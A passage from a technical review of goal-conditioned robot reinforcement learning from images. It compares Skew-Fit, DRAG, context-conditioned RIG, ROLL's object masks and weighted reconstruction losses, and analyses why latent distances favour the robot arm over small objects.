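Skew-Fit's robot experiments used six seeds and, unlike RIG's, scored only the object. Reweighting roughly halved the puck's final distance from its target compared with uniform sampling from memory. Without Skew-Fit, the VAE often generated goals with the puck at its starting point and the door closed, but with Skew-Fit both varied. In the pick-up task, the rate at which the arm lifted the object rose significantly during practice with Skew-Fit but hardly changed with earlier methods. A physical arm using Skew-Fit began opening a door occasionally after three hours and succeeded in 95% of attempts by the end of training, while ordinary RIG began opening it only after five hours.

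Skew-Fit compared less favourably with RIG when Nguyen and colleagues later ran both as baselines for their physics-based method. On pushing, the final distance was 0.11 for RIG and about 0.10 for Skew-Fit. On picking and placing, Skew-Fit did worse, at 0.25 against RIG's 0.13. The advantage of reweighting therefore seems to depend on the implementation or the task. Skew-Fit also left the puck out of place in Wang and colleagues' pushing task with barriers.

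One possible weakness of Skew-Fit is that it also measures rarity by pixels. If the code omits the puck, the decoder draws it in its usual place, and an image with the puck elsewhere has an extra squared error of 2nc². This lowers the image's log-density by nc²/s². Skew-Fit fixes s² at 1, so the reduction for the example puck is 0.2, and at α = −1 the image gets only about 1.2 times the usual weight. For an unencoded object of 1,000 pixels with the same contrast, the reduction is 10 and the weight rises by a factor of about 22,000. By this estimate, Skew-Fit can find rare door positions much more easily than rare positions of a faint puck. Repeated practice may still amplify a small initial preference, because each round adds new images to the memory.

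### Learning the weights with a second network

*Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) places Skew-Fit within a broader approach, distributionally robust optimisation. Robust training minimises the loss under whichever weighting of the training images makes it highest, with a limit on how uneven the weights may become, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. For a VAE, this worst-case weighting puts the most weight on the images to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability.

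If each image can have its own weight, the best weights are proportional to q(s)^(−1/λ), where λ sets how strongly the method discourages uneven weights. This is Skew-Fit with α = −1/λ. As λ grows, the weights approach equality and the method approaches ordinary RIG.

With this formula, a small change in the VAE can abruptly change an image's weight, so Castanet and colleagues train a second network to assign the weights. It takes an image as input, learns much more slowly than the VAE, and tends to give similar images similar weights. The policy also receives its codes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the meaning of the codes does not shift suddenly. The full method is called DRAG.

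Castanet and colleagues tested DRAG in four simulated mazes and on a simulated arm that starts out enclosed by walls, using six seeds and four million training steps. They measured success coverage, the proportion of evenly spaced test goals that the policy could reach. DRAG averaged about 80%. RIG remained stuck in the part of the maze it had already explored, and even its best combination with a separate method for choosing goals stayed below 60%. Skew-Fit often avoided getting stuck, but its results varied widely between runs.

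These results strongly support the claim that poor coverage can limit an encoder and that better goals alone do not solve the problem. If the code contains no point for an unexplored area, no method of choosing among codes can select a goal there. But none of the tasks involved moving an object. In the mazes, only a red dot marking the agent moved, and in the other task, only the arm did. The maze results show that an encoder can represent something small when nothing else in the picture varies, but not whether it would represent a puck while an arm moves around it. DRAG's reward was also a fixed bonus for coming within a threshold of the goal code, rather than the latent distance itself, so the experiments did not test whether an object contributes enough to a distance to guide learning step by step.

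### Separating what changes within an episode

Reweighting does not help with variation unrelated to the robot's actions. If the puck's colour changes from episode to episode, a VAE has to use capacity to encode the colour, and it may generate a goal image with a red puck when only a blue one is on the table. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a context-conditioned version of RIG.

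The system stores the first image of each episode. One encoder compresses it into a context code, which has no information penalty. A second encoder compresses the current image, with access to the first image, into an ordinary code that is penalised for the information it carries. The decoder uses both codes to rebuild the current image. Because only the second code is penalised, the best solution puts everything that stays the same during the episode, such as the background and the puck's colour, into the context code. The second code then only needs to represent what changes.

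The system generates a goal by sampling a new penalised code and combining it with the context of the current episode, so the goal shows the puck that is on the table. The current code and the goal code share this context, so it cancels out of the latent distance, and colour and background no longer affect the reward.

In a simulated pushing task with a new puck colour in every episode, this version approached the performance of an oracle with true positions, while ordinary RIG never improved on its initial random policy. On a physical arm, the system learned from about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects, followed by a small amount of further practice. The 2019 paper reports latent distances alongside measurements of the object:

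| Final distance to goal | RIG | Context-conditioned RIG |
|---|---|---|
| Between context-conditioned codes | 2.37 ± 0.97 | 1.66 ± 0.63 |
| Between ordinary VAE codes | 2.41 ± 0.93 | 2.17 ± 0.88 |
| Object's centre in the image (pixels) | 93.9 ± 41.7 | 56.8 ± 34.5 |
| Object on the table (cm) | 17.1 ± 8.2 | 14.0 ± 6.9 |

All four measures improved. The context-conditioned latent distance fell by 30%, the object's distance in the image by 40%, and its physical distance by only 18%. The physical distances are medians over ten attempts and the others are means over 40, so the differences between these percentages may be due to chance. With objects absent from the training data, the physical distance was 11.5 ± 2.9 cm. The table shows that a lower latent distance can accompany better placement of the object, but it gives only averages for each method, so it cannot show whether the attempts with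 the lowest latent distance also placed the object best.

With this method, colour, lighting and background no longer take up capacity in the penalised code, but the arm still does because it moves during every episode. Conditioning on the first image may even reduce the puck's variance. If the puck starts in a different place each time, an ordinary VAE needs to encode its position to rebuild the images. Here the context code already contains the starting position, so encoding the puck in the penalised code improves reconstruction only when the puck moves later, which it doesn't do in episodes where the arm misses it.

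### Object size as a limit on better coverage

The puck's total pixel variance cannot exceed nc², however evenly its positions are distributed, because the sum of squared probabilities in the formula is never negative. This limit is 0.2 for the example puck and 10 for the 1,000-pixel arm. Better coverage can bring an object closer to its limit, but only changing its size, its contrast or the loss can raise the limit. Reweighting can also increase the arm's variance, because images of unusual arm positions are rare too.

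Distributing a small object's positions evenly also splits its variance among many patterns, each of which may fall below the threshold. Deep networks can merge such patterns, so the linear model does not show whether coverage is enough in practice. An experiment could test this by varying the puck's diameter, keeping the distribution of positions fixed, and training a probe to read the puck's position from the code. None of these papers reports such a test for an object that a robot moves. Skew-Fit's imagined goals show the puck in varied places, which suggests that the code contains its position, but a decoder can also infer a likely position for the puck from the arm's position.

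In one task, which involved picking up a small cube, Pong and colleagues overlaid the cube with a larger sphere to make it easier for the agent to see. The sphere had no physical effect, so the arm still had to grasp the cube. Skew-Fit's success on this task therefore reflects both better coverage and the object's larger size in the encoder's images, and the two effects can't be separated without results for the bare cube.

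## The case for masking out everything but the object

Enlarging the cube made it easier for the encoder to represent without changing the task. Masking goes further by blanking every pixel that does not belong to the object, so the code cannot include the arm. If people usually care only about the objects in a goal image, as Wang and colleagues hold, whatever the arm adds to the latent distance is an error. Their system, ROLL (Reinforcement learning with Object Level Learning), adds masking to Skew-Fit, so Skew-Fit is the natural baseline.

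### Finding the object by elimination

ROLL has to produce masks for objects it has never seen, so it identifies everything that is not an object and keeps the rest. The robot first moves at random over an empty table while a fixed camera records 2,000 images. A standard background-subtraction program learns the usual range of values at each pixel and labels any value outside that range as foreground. Only the robot moves in these images, so the foreground is the robot. Wang and colleagues use these labels, instead of hand-drawn masks, to train a network that finds the robot's pixels in a single image.

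When an object is on the table, background subtraction returns the robot and the object together. The network then removes the robot's pixels, leaving the object mask. This works for any number of objects of any shape, but it does not tell them apart. A ball left on the table by accident becomes part of the mask along with the puck.

Wang and colleagues used some prior information about the objects in their experiments, although they say that ROLL needs none. The robot-finding network had only seen images without objects, and it worked better after they added artificial objects to its training images. They made the artificial objects from masks of objects similar to the ones in the tests.

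### One encoder for the policy, another for the goal

The policy still needs the arm's position to steer it, so ROLL trains two VAEs. The scene encoder compresses the whole image, and the policy and value function take its code as the current state. The object encoder compresses the masked image, and its code defines the goal and the reward. Imagined goals are sampled from the object encoder's distribution, so they specify a position for the puck but not for the arm. The reward is the negative squared distance between the object codes of the current image and the goal.

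In the linear model, the code can include a small puck only if the puck's own variance exceeds βs², so erasing the arm is not enough. Masking does remove the arm's contribution to the distance and free the code entries that the arm would have filled. It can also raise the puck's contrast by replacing the table with blank pixels. If the encoder receives the mask itself, with 1 for the object and 0 elsewhere, the contrast is 1, and the 20-pixel puck from the earlier example has a variance of up to 20 instead of 0.2. If the encoder receives the object in its original colours on black, as it might in a system like ROLL, the gain depends on the colours, and a black puck would vanish.

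Wang and colleagues also change the training images. They train the object encoder on 2,000 images with the object placed at random, so its position varies about as much as it can. Because the arm is absent from these images, the decoder can no longer infer the puck's position from the arm's. A reconstruction with the puck in the right place is therefore better evidence that the code contains the puck's position.

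However, the object encoder does not help the policy locate the puck. The policy receives the object code of the goal but only the scene code of the current image. If the scene code omitted the puck, the policy would have no information about its current position. ROLL's success thus suggests that a whole-image code can contain enough information about the puck to act on, even when distances in that code make a poor reward. This evidence is only suggestive, because the puck starts from the same spot in two of the three pushing tasks, so a policy could partly rely on a memorised route. The scene encoder also continues to train on images from the improving policy, in which the puck moves more.

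### When the arm hides the object

Occlusion is a bigger problem for masked images than for whole-image encoders. When the arm passes in front of the puck, the masked image contains only a fragment of the puck or nothing, so its code contains little information about where the puck is. This happens most often during pushing, which is also when the reward matters most.

ROLL handles occlusion by relying on the fact that objects usually move smoothly and that the arm hides them for only a few frames. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, takes the object encoder's code ẑₜ for each frame t and outputs a corrected code zₜ, which ROLL uses for the reward. One term of the training loss, ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖², keeps the corrected code close to the encoder's code.

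The other part is the matching loss. Training takes a recorded sequence of masked images, picks one frame t, deletes some of the object's pixels in it, and runs the network on both the original and the damaged sequence. The loss is

(1/(T − t + 1)) Σᵢ₌ₜᵀ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖²,

where zᵢ* is the output for frame i of the damaged sequence and T is the last frame. To make the two outputs agree at frame t, the network has to infer the missing information from earlier frames. A network that gave the same output for every image would also bring this loss to zero, but the first part of the loss penalises that. A similar loss trains the object encoder to give a damaged image nearly the same code as the intact one.

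Wang and colleagues tested this on the pushing task in which the arm hides the puck most. They deleted 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame of each sequence, then looked for the undamaged frame whose code was closest to the damaged frame's. The error is the distance between the puck's true positions in the two frames. It averaged about 1 cm with the recurrent network and the matching loss, 2.2 cm with the recurrent network alone, and 3.1 cm with only the object encoder. The puck's goals in this task span only 5 cm along a corridor, so an error of 3.1 cm makes it hard to tell one goal from another. But the test damaged only one frame per sequence and left 15% of the puck visible. An arm that hides the whole puck for many frames would be a harder case.

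### ROLL against Skew-Fit

Wang and colleagues compared ROLL with Skew-Fit on five simulated tasks, with six random seeds each. In three of them the arm pushes a puck, once on an open table and twice on tables where barriers form corridors. In the fourth it opens a door to a given angle, and in the fifth it picks up an object. They scored each system only on how far the object ended up from its goal. ROLL learned much faster than Skew-Fit in four tasks and finished with the object much closer to its goal. On door opening the two systems did about equally well.

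The difference was largest in the two tasks with barriers, where Skew-Fit's policies aligned the arm instead of the puck. The layout of these tasks makes that likely, because the goal image shows the arm in the corridor where it starts and the puck in the other corridor, at least 10 cm away. To deliver the puck, the arm has to leave its position in the goal image.

Ignoring the puck can even be the best policy, because the reward accumulates over the episode. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a misplaced arm adds 2 to the latent distance and a misplaced puck adds 0.1. An episode lasts 50 steps. If the arm reaches its own target in 5 steps and stays there, the distances add up to about 5 × 2 + 45 × 0.1 = 14.5. If it spends 30 steps delivering the puck first, they add up to at least 60. Under these assumptions, better exploration or a more accurate value function would not help, because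 ignoring the puck earns more reward.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance by placing the hand and the object independently in nine simulated manipulation tasks. Moving only the hand by 5 cm increased the latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object just outside its target zone. Arm dominance is not peculiar to reconstruction, since this encoder was not trained to reconstruct images and the same bias appeared in raw pixels and four other encoders.

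Sakib and colleagues also found a workaround, which is to use closer goals. A planner that used this distance solved none of 72 episodes when the goal was the final image, but 65 when the goal was a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. When the goal is that close, matching the recorded arm pose moves the object as it moved in the recording. This is an argument against masking out the arm when demonstrations exist, but RIG and ROLL are meant for robots that have none.

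### How far the evidence supports the mask

To explain ROLL's advantage, Wang and colleagues plotted the latent distance between images and a goal image against the object's true distance to the goal. In all five tasks, distance in the object code followed the true distance much more closely than distance in the scene code did. These plots are the most direct evidence that masking improves the reward, but they cover only one goal per task and don't include correlation coefficients.

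Neither the plots nor the comparison with Skew-Fit isolates the effect of the mask. ROLL's object encoder trained on images of randomly placed objects. For fairness, Wang and colleagues also pretrained Skew-Fit's encoder, but on the scene encoder's images, which came from a random policy that seldom moves the puck. ROLL's encoder thus had both a mask and better coverage, and coverage alone can determine whether an encoder represents the puck. The missing control is a whole-image encoder trained on the randomly placed objects. RIG's results with uniformly sampled images suggest that such an encoder would do better than Skew-Fit's did. It would still encode the arm, so it would probably fail in the corridors for the reason just given.

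The ablations also don't separate the effect of the mask from that of better coverage. In the task with the most occlusion, ROLL learned more slowly and varied widely between seeds without the matching loss, and learned very poorly without the recurrent network. It did not learn at all when the scene encoder replaced the object encoder, but that change removes both the mask and the better coverage. Other tasks need the matching loss less than these results suggest. In the corridor task, where the arm rarely hides the puck, a strong matching loss on the object encoder made learning slightly worse.

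### The tie on door opening

The door result fits the idea that masking helps small objects most. A swinging door changes far more pixels than a sliding puck, so a whole-image encoder should represent the door's angle well and give it a large share of the latent distance, which leaves masking little to correct. The distance plot for the door shows that the object code still tracked the angle better than the scene code did, but the scene code was good enough.

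Other differences between the tasks could explain the tie. The simulator resets the puck after each episode but leaves the door where it is, so images of the door are likely to be more varied. The arm also has to pull the door, and if a goal image shows the arm still at the handle, moving the arm to match the image moves the door too. The pick-up task suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Its object was surrounded by the enlarged sphere, and Skew-Fit's code had 16 entries, the same as for the door, yet ROLL still did much better. A convincing test would vary only the size of the door or puck.

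### What ROLL assumes about the scene

Background subtraction fails if the background changes, because a moved lamp or a person walking past would appear in the mask as an object. Wang and colleagues reply that fixed cameras and tables are common in robotics and that other segmentation methods could replace theirs. Later systems support the second point. In *VG-Steer* (2026), a vision-language model draws a box around each object that an instruction names, a segmentation network turns the boxes into masks, and a video tracker carries the masks from frame to frame. *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses text prompts to get separate masks for the robot and the target, without modeling the background. These systems can also pick out one object among several, which ROLL cannot, but someone has to name the object first.

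RIG's robot gathers its own images, whereas ROLL relies on a person to place the object at random in many positions. Wang and colleagues suggest moving it a few times, then shifting, rotating and cropping those images to produce the rest. That should work better for masked images than for whole ones, since a shifted mask of a puck looks like a mask of a puck elsewhere. It would not reproduce the way an object's outline changes with the viewing angle.

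The recurrent network cannot help if the arm hides the object in the goal image, because a single photograph has no earlier frames. The user therefore has to take the picture with the object in view. RIG has a similar weakness, but its encoding still contains the rest of the scene.

Masking also erases things that affect how the robot should move. The barriers in the corridor tasks are part of the static background, so they disappear from the masked image. ROLL avoids the worst of this by giving its policy the code of the whole scene. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, make the general case for this choice. One of their tasks, putting a can in its place, has a version with an obstacle in the direct path and a version without. A policy that sees only the can and its destination cannot tell which version it faces. Their encoder leaves every part of the image in place and adds a learned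 marker to the features inside the masks. In scenes with extra clutter, policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with this encoder and 41.0% with an ordinary one. (Another way to keep the context is to use the mask inside the reconstruction loss.)

This does not improve the reward, which in ROLL still does not account for the barriers. A puck directly across a barrier from its goal has nearly the same object code as one at the goal, even though the way around may be long.

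### Testing the idea on a physical robot

Wang and colleagues could not test ROLL on a real robot arm because the pandemic disrupted access to their laboratory. They showed that the segmentation works on real camera images if a depth camera helps separate objects from shadows and reflections.

Cong, Liang and colleagues (2022) did run a simpler system on a physical robot. In *Reinforcement Learning With Vision-Proprioception Model for Robot Planar Pushing*, they trained a VAE on 20,000 masks of 18 differently shaped objects. Their policy receives the six-number code of the object's mask, the code of the goal mask, and the position of the pushing rod, calculated from the robot's joint angles. It therefore needs no scene encoder to locate the arm, but it would not detect an obstacle. They put the camera under a transparent table to avoid occlusion and painted the objects red so that a colour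 filter could find them.

In simulation, this policy succeeded more often than RIG. On the physical arm, with no further training, the average final error for seven objects ranged from 3.1 to 5.5 cm, compared with 2.9 to 5.2 cm in simulation. Four of these objects were new to the system. Cong and colleagues attribute the worst result, for an object with a concave outline, to the encoder not having learned that shape.

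Their decoder usually reproduced an object's position and rough shape but got its rotation and sharp corners slightly wrong. Burgess and colleagues had observed the same pattern in their images of a single shape. Masking removes the competition between the arm and the object, but the reconstruction loss still favours the features of the object that change the most pixels. If the task depends on where a cup's handle points, for example, the handle could be represented as weakly in a code for the cup as the puck is in a code for the whole scene.

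Cong and colleagues also compared three rewards in simulation. The best was a signal for whether the object was within 5 cm of its goal, measured from true positions, and it led to a success rate of about 90%. The negative latent distance between the masks' codes also produced a working policy, but the negative true distance did not. They don't explain this result. Still, it means that a reward can follow the object's distance perfectly and be hard to learn from, which limits what we can conclude from ROLL's distance plots.

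### Measuring distance on the mask itself

Once a system has a mask, it may not need an encoder to measure distance. It can compare the mask's centroid, the average position of its pixels, with the centroid of the goal mask. Unlike pixel distance, the distance between centroids keeps falling as the puck approaches a target it does not yet overlap. A small object also counts as much as a large one. However, centroid distance does not capture rotation, which Cong and colleagues' encoder captures at least roughly.

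*DOCK* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested such distances on 21 simulated kitchen tasks in which an arm must put down an object it is holding. For each task, they simulated 300 short action sequences and checked whether a distance ranked the outcomes in the same order as the object's true distance from the goal. They then let a planner use each distance to complete the tasks. The planner's predictions came from the simulator, so only the distance could mislead it. They rendered every scene with and without the arm. In the table, the whole-image and pooled distances use features from DINOv3, a large network trained without reconstructing pixels.

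| Distance to the goal | Rank correlation, arm removed | Rank correlation, arm visible | Tasks solved, arm removed | Tasks solved, arm visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image features | 0.045 | 0.200 | 8 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Features averaged over the object mask | 0.346 | 0.114 | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Mask centroid | 0.868 | 0.452 | 9 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Mask centroid and size | 0.837 | 0.213 | 10 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
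| True object distance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

The centroid ranked outcomes far better than any distance between a pretrained network's features. Liu and Ding also tried weighting the whole-image comparison by the mask, so that only differences at the object's location counted. This did not help consistently, probably because of the plateau that also affects pixel distance: the features at the target location hardly change until the object gets there.

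Occlusion by the arm lowers the correlation from 0.868 to 0.452. Segmentation errors cannot be the cause, because the masks come from the simulator. The arm hides part of the object, which shifts the centroid, or all of it, which leaves the mask empty. In one of the 21 tasks the goal mask was empty, and the planner kept the arm still. Occlusion affects mask size more than the centroid. Mask size indicates how far the object is from the camera, and without the arm, adding it to the centroid cut the average error of the top-ranked outcome from 50 to 23 mm. With the arm in view, adding it reduced the correlation to 0.213.

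When the object's shape matters, a system can compare whole masks. *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (2025) describes a robot that combs hair towards a style shown in a goal image. Its planner uses the Chamfer distance between the predicted and goal masks, which is based on how far each pixel of one mask is from the nearest pixel of the other. This distance keeps growing as the masks move farther apart, and unlike the centroid, it responds to shape.

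### Dynamic object masks

All of these methods compare the current mask with a goal mask. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses no goal mask. The user names a target object, a detector finds it in every new camera image, and the system adds the object's mask to the image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. The robot's task is to reach the object, and its policy receives the three latest images with their masks. The mask is usually a filled rectangle around the object. More exact outlines worked slightly worse, perhaps because rectangles make different objects look more alike.

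The masks can come from a simulator, a colour filter, or a pretrained detector such as Detic or Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description. The policy only has to learn to move towards the marked region, whatever is in it. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, shows that this helps with new objects. When a picture of the target specified the goal, a simulated arm grasped 62% of familiar objects but only 28% of new ones. With exact masks, it grasped about 90% of both.

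The mask can also provide the reward. If R₀ is the fraction of the image's pixels that the mask covers, the reward is

R = 2/(1 + e^(−10R₀)) − 1.

This value is 0 when the target is out of view and approaches 1 as the target fills the image. For small masks it is about 5R₀, so the formula magnifies small changes while the target is still far away. The arm's pixels do not affect the value.

The reward still depends on pixel area, but now only on the target's. An object's area in the image is proportional to the square of the ratio of its width to its distance. If a target covers 0.5% of the image at 40 cm and 2% at 20 cm, moving between those distances raises the reward from 0.025 to 0.100. For a target half as wide, the mask is a quarter of the size, and the same movement raises the reward from 0.006 to 0.025. The arm and the background earn nothing, so the target is the only source of reward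 in its episode, but a smaller target gives a weaker signal, which a noisy learner will find harder to use. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a similar reward with limits on the area. Any mask below 1,000 pixels earns the same amount, so this part of the reward gives no guidance while the object is small in the image. Other terms reward the object's position and its overlap with a target region.

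Shahriar and colleagues report a 99% success rate for reaching both familiar and new objects, but these agents trained with a reward based on the true distance to the target, not the mask reward. They received the mask only as a description of the goal. The tests were in simulation, with two types of arm and eleven seeds, and an attempt succeeded if the gripper came within 10 cm of the object. Agents given the target's exact 3D position instead of a mask did almost as well, at just under 99%.

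In a separate experiment, agents with the mask reward took about as many steps to reach the target as those with the distance reward, and their training was more stable. However, training still required the true distance, because the mask did not replace the distance reward's bonus for coming within 10 cm. The mask reward had a clearer advantage when agents had to pick objects up. They earned it only while the target was between the gripper's fingers in the image, which taught them to line up the gripper. Nine of eleven training runs with the mask reward exceeded 90% success, compared with two of eleven for agents that had the target's position and a distance reward.

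The approach also works on physical robots. Shahriar and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real arm with masks from Grounding DINO. The arm came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of attempts with familiar objects and 92% with new ones. Another arm learned to reach four objects entirely in the real world, using masks from Detic. Training it with Grounding DINO masks failed because the agent pursued false detections that earned it reward.

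None of these experiments repeats the test that Skew-Fit's policies failed in the corridors. In a reaching task, the robot's own movement is the outcome the user wants. The mask identifies the object to approach but doesn't specify where it should end up. For the pick-up task, Shahriar and colleagues had to add a separate reward for height, and they blanked the mask as soon as both fingers touched the object. A user who wants a puck in a particular place still needs a goal image or a goal mask.

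The area reward also requires a camera that moves with the robot, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. A camera near the gripper sees the target grow as the gripper approaches. In images from a fixed camera, like those in ROLL and in Cong and colleagues' system, a stationary target stays the same size however close the gripper gets. If the arm blocks part of the target, its visible area shrinks, and the reward falls just as the robot is about to succeed.

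## The case for weighting the reconstruction loss

An object mask does not have to change what the encoder sees. It can instead change how much each reconstruction error counts. A weighted reconstruction loss has the form

Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the true value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is the decoder's prediction and wᵢ is the weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. Higher weights on the puck make it more costly for the code to omit the puck, while the arm and the barriers stay in the image and can stay in the code. One encoder could then serve both the policy and the reward, whereas ROLL needs one for each. The system also needs the mask only during training, so a segmentation error at test time can't hide the object from the robot.

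### How a weight changes the code

In the linear VAE, weighting a pixel by w has the same effect as dividing s² by w for that pixel. If all of a factor's pixels have this weight, its reconstruction loss is rwL/(2s²) instead of rL/(2s²). The weight therefore multiplies the factor's pixel variance, and the code includes the factor if wL is greater than βs².

The example puck has a pixel variance of 0.2 and the arm has 10, so w = 50 makes them equal. But a VAE may not need such a large weight. With βs² set to 0.2, the unweighted VAE omits the puck. The table below compares the VAE at this setting with a plain autoencoder that preserves weighted pixel distances.

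| Weight on the puck | Weighted pixel variance | Puck's code variance in the VAE | Puck's share of squared distance, VAE | Puck's share, plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 40% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 45% | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.98 | 50% | 50% |

In the VAE, a small weight is enough to raise the puck above the threshold, and the penalty then gives the puck a large share of the distance, whereas in the plain autoencoder that share grows only as fast as the weight.

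The penalty also limits the variance of each entry's mean to 1, so the puck's entry can match the arm's but never outweigh it. If the arm fills seven entries and the puck two, the puck's share cannot exceed about 22%.

Even a share well short of 100% can change which policy is best. In the earlier example of a 50-step episode, a misplaced arm added 2 to the latent distance and a misplaced puck added 0.1, so ignoring the puck earned the most reward. Suppose weighting raises the puck's contribution to 2 as well. A policy that aligns the arm in 5 steps and stays there accumulates a distance of 5 × √8 + 45 × 2, or about 104. A policy that spends 30 steps delivering the puck and 5 more returning the arm accumulates 30 × √8 + 5 × 2, or about 95. Delivering the puck now earns more reward, though only by a small margin.

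An engineer could also lower the weight on the arm. At βs² = 0.2, any weight below 0.02 on the arm's pixels would remove the arm from the code, much as a mask does. The policy would then need to get the arm's position from somewhere else, such as the joint angles.

### Weights that move with the object

These calculations assume that the weights stay on the same pixels. Because the puck moves, the weights must either cover every place it can reach or follow it from image to image. Covering the whole table also increases the weight on the arm whenever the arm passes over the table. Weights that follow the puck avoid this, but they give no extra weight to a puck that the decoder draws in the wrong place.

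Suppose the puck is equally likely to be in any of m places that do not overlap. Its pixels have weight w, and all others have weight 1. If the code omits the puck's position, the best the decoder can do is draw a faint puck in every place, with a fraction w/(w + m − 1) of the true contrast. The average loss is then

nc² · w(m − 1)/(w + m − 1).

With ten possible places and no extra weight, the loss from omitting the puck's position is 0.9nc². With w = 50, the decoder draws a puck in each of the ten places at 85% of the true contrast, and the loss is 7.6nc². The fiftyfold weight multiplies the loss by only 8.5, and no weight could multiply it by more than ten. With a hundred places, the same weight multiplies it by about 34, so the problem is less severe for a small object that can be almost anywhere.

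The problem is worst when the loss ignores everything outside the mask. The decoder can then draw a full-contrast puck at every position without increasing the loss, so the code doesn't need to contain the puck's position. A loss can prevent this by also weighting the pixels where the decoder draws the object, or by requiring the decoder to output black everywhere else.

Very large weights also magnify noise in the object's pixels. If camera noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, its variance in each pixel is 0.0004. At βs² = 0.05, a weight above 125 would make the noise in a single puck pixel worth encoding. Some systems also rescale the weights to average 1, so raising one lowers the others. In a 48-by-48 image, a weight of 1,000 on the puck's 20 pixels would leave every other pixel with a weight of about 0.1. The arm's weighted pixel variance would fall from 10 to about 1, and a policy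 that relies on the code would get a less accurate picture of the arm.

### Reconstructing only the relevant parts

Researchers have mostly tested weighted losses for purposes other than measuring distance to a goal image. Of the studies discussed here, only the one on goal-aware prediction used a latent distance to a goal. The others trained policies with an ordinary task reward or from demonstrations, judged generated images or videos, or read an object's position from the latent code.

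*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) modifies Dreamer and uses an ordinary task reward. Dreamer compresses camera images into a latent state and rebuilds the images from it. It also learns a world model, a network that predicts how the scene and the reward will change in response to actions, and trains its policy on those predictions. When Kim and colleagues put videos of driving cars behind six simulated control tasks, the unmodified Dreamer failed at all six. They attribute this to the latent state having to describe the videos.

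Their version, Segmentation Dreamer, still gives the encoder the full image, but the decoder's target is the image with all irrelevant pixels set to black. If m is the mask, with 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, the loss is

Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − mᵢxᵢ)².

This loss differs from Σᵢ mᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)², which would ignore errors outside the mask. Here, an object drawn in the wrong place against the black background adds to the loss, so the decoder can't reduce the loss by drawing the object everywhere. With exact masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer did about as well with the videos as Dreamer did without them.

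Masks from a segmentation network are less reliable. When the network misses part of an object, the target shows black there, and the encoder learns to leave that part out. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder to predict the mask from the latent state. The loss skips any pixel where this decoder predicts an object but the segmentation network found none. With a segmentation network adapted from a single labelled image, this raised the average return from 486 to 619 on a simulated cheetah running task and from 557 to 730 for a two-legged walker. However, skipping pixels means the loss again fails to penalize some misplaced objects. On the cheetah task, the reconstructions recovered much more of the body but also included somewhat more pixels outside it.

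The same experiments directly compare this with masking the encoder's input, as ROLL does for its object encoder. When Kim and colleagues masked the input as well as the target, the average return fell on five of the six tasks, to 524 for the cheetah and 589 for the walker. On the sixth task it rose from 597 to 642, which is within the margin of error. They explain that a segmentation error in the input hides part of the scene from the policy, whereas an error in the target only makes training noisier. This is good evidence for using imperfect masks in the loss rather than the input.

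For six manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, Segmentation Dreamer used a segmentation network tuned on ten labelled images. Over four random seeds, it did better overall than earlier methods that avoid reconstructing images. Its advantage was largest with small objects, as in the task of pressing a button on a coffee machine. This fits the pixel-variance account, but the tasks differ in more than object size. The coffee-machine task also ran for only 30,000 steps, so the result mainly concerns how quickly the methods learn.

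These results do not show whether weighting can stop the arm from dominating a distance, because the masks include the robot arm as well as the object. In the running example, such a mask would remove lighting changes on the table, but the arm's pixel variance would still be fifty times the puck's. The source of the reward also matters, because a policy can learn to use even a faint trace of the object in the code if its reward depends on the object. A policy rewarded for reducing latent distance has much less reason to do so.

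### Reconstructing the difference from the goal

A mask requires someone to identify the relevant objects. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, instead use the goal image to determine what the code should contain. (This is a different Nair from the first author of RIG.) Their encoder takes the current image x and the goal image x_g together and produces a code z. The decoder D then rebuilds the difference between the two images, with the loss

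‖(x_g − x) − D(z)‖².

The target is zero wherever the current image matches the goal image, so an object already in place takes up no capacity. Training needs no labels, because the last image of each recorded sequence serves as its goal.

The method works with a planner, which predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Nair, Savarese and Finn prove that the planner can tolerate larger errors for worse sequences. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best sequence and cᵢ the true cost of another. The planner is guaranteed to choose a sequence whose true cost is within ε of c₁ if the predicted cost of the best sequence is off by less than ε, and the predicted cost of every sequence more than ε worse is off by less than cᵢ − c₁ − ε. A model with limited capacity should therefore be most accurate for sequences that nearly reach the goal. Predicting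 the difference image encourages this because the image gets simpler as the scene approaches the goal. Over 1,000 random action sequences, goal-aware prediction had the highest average error of the methods compared, but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences.

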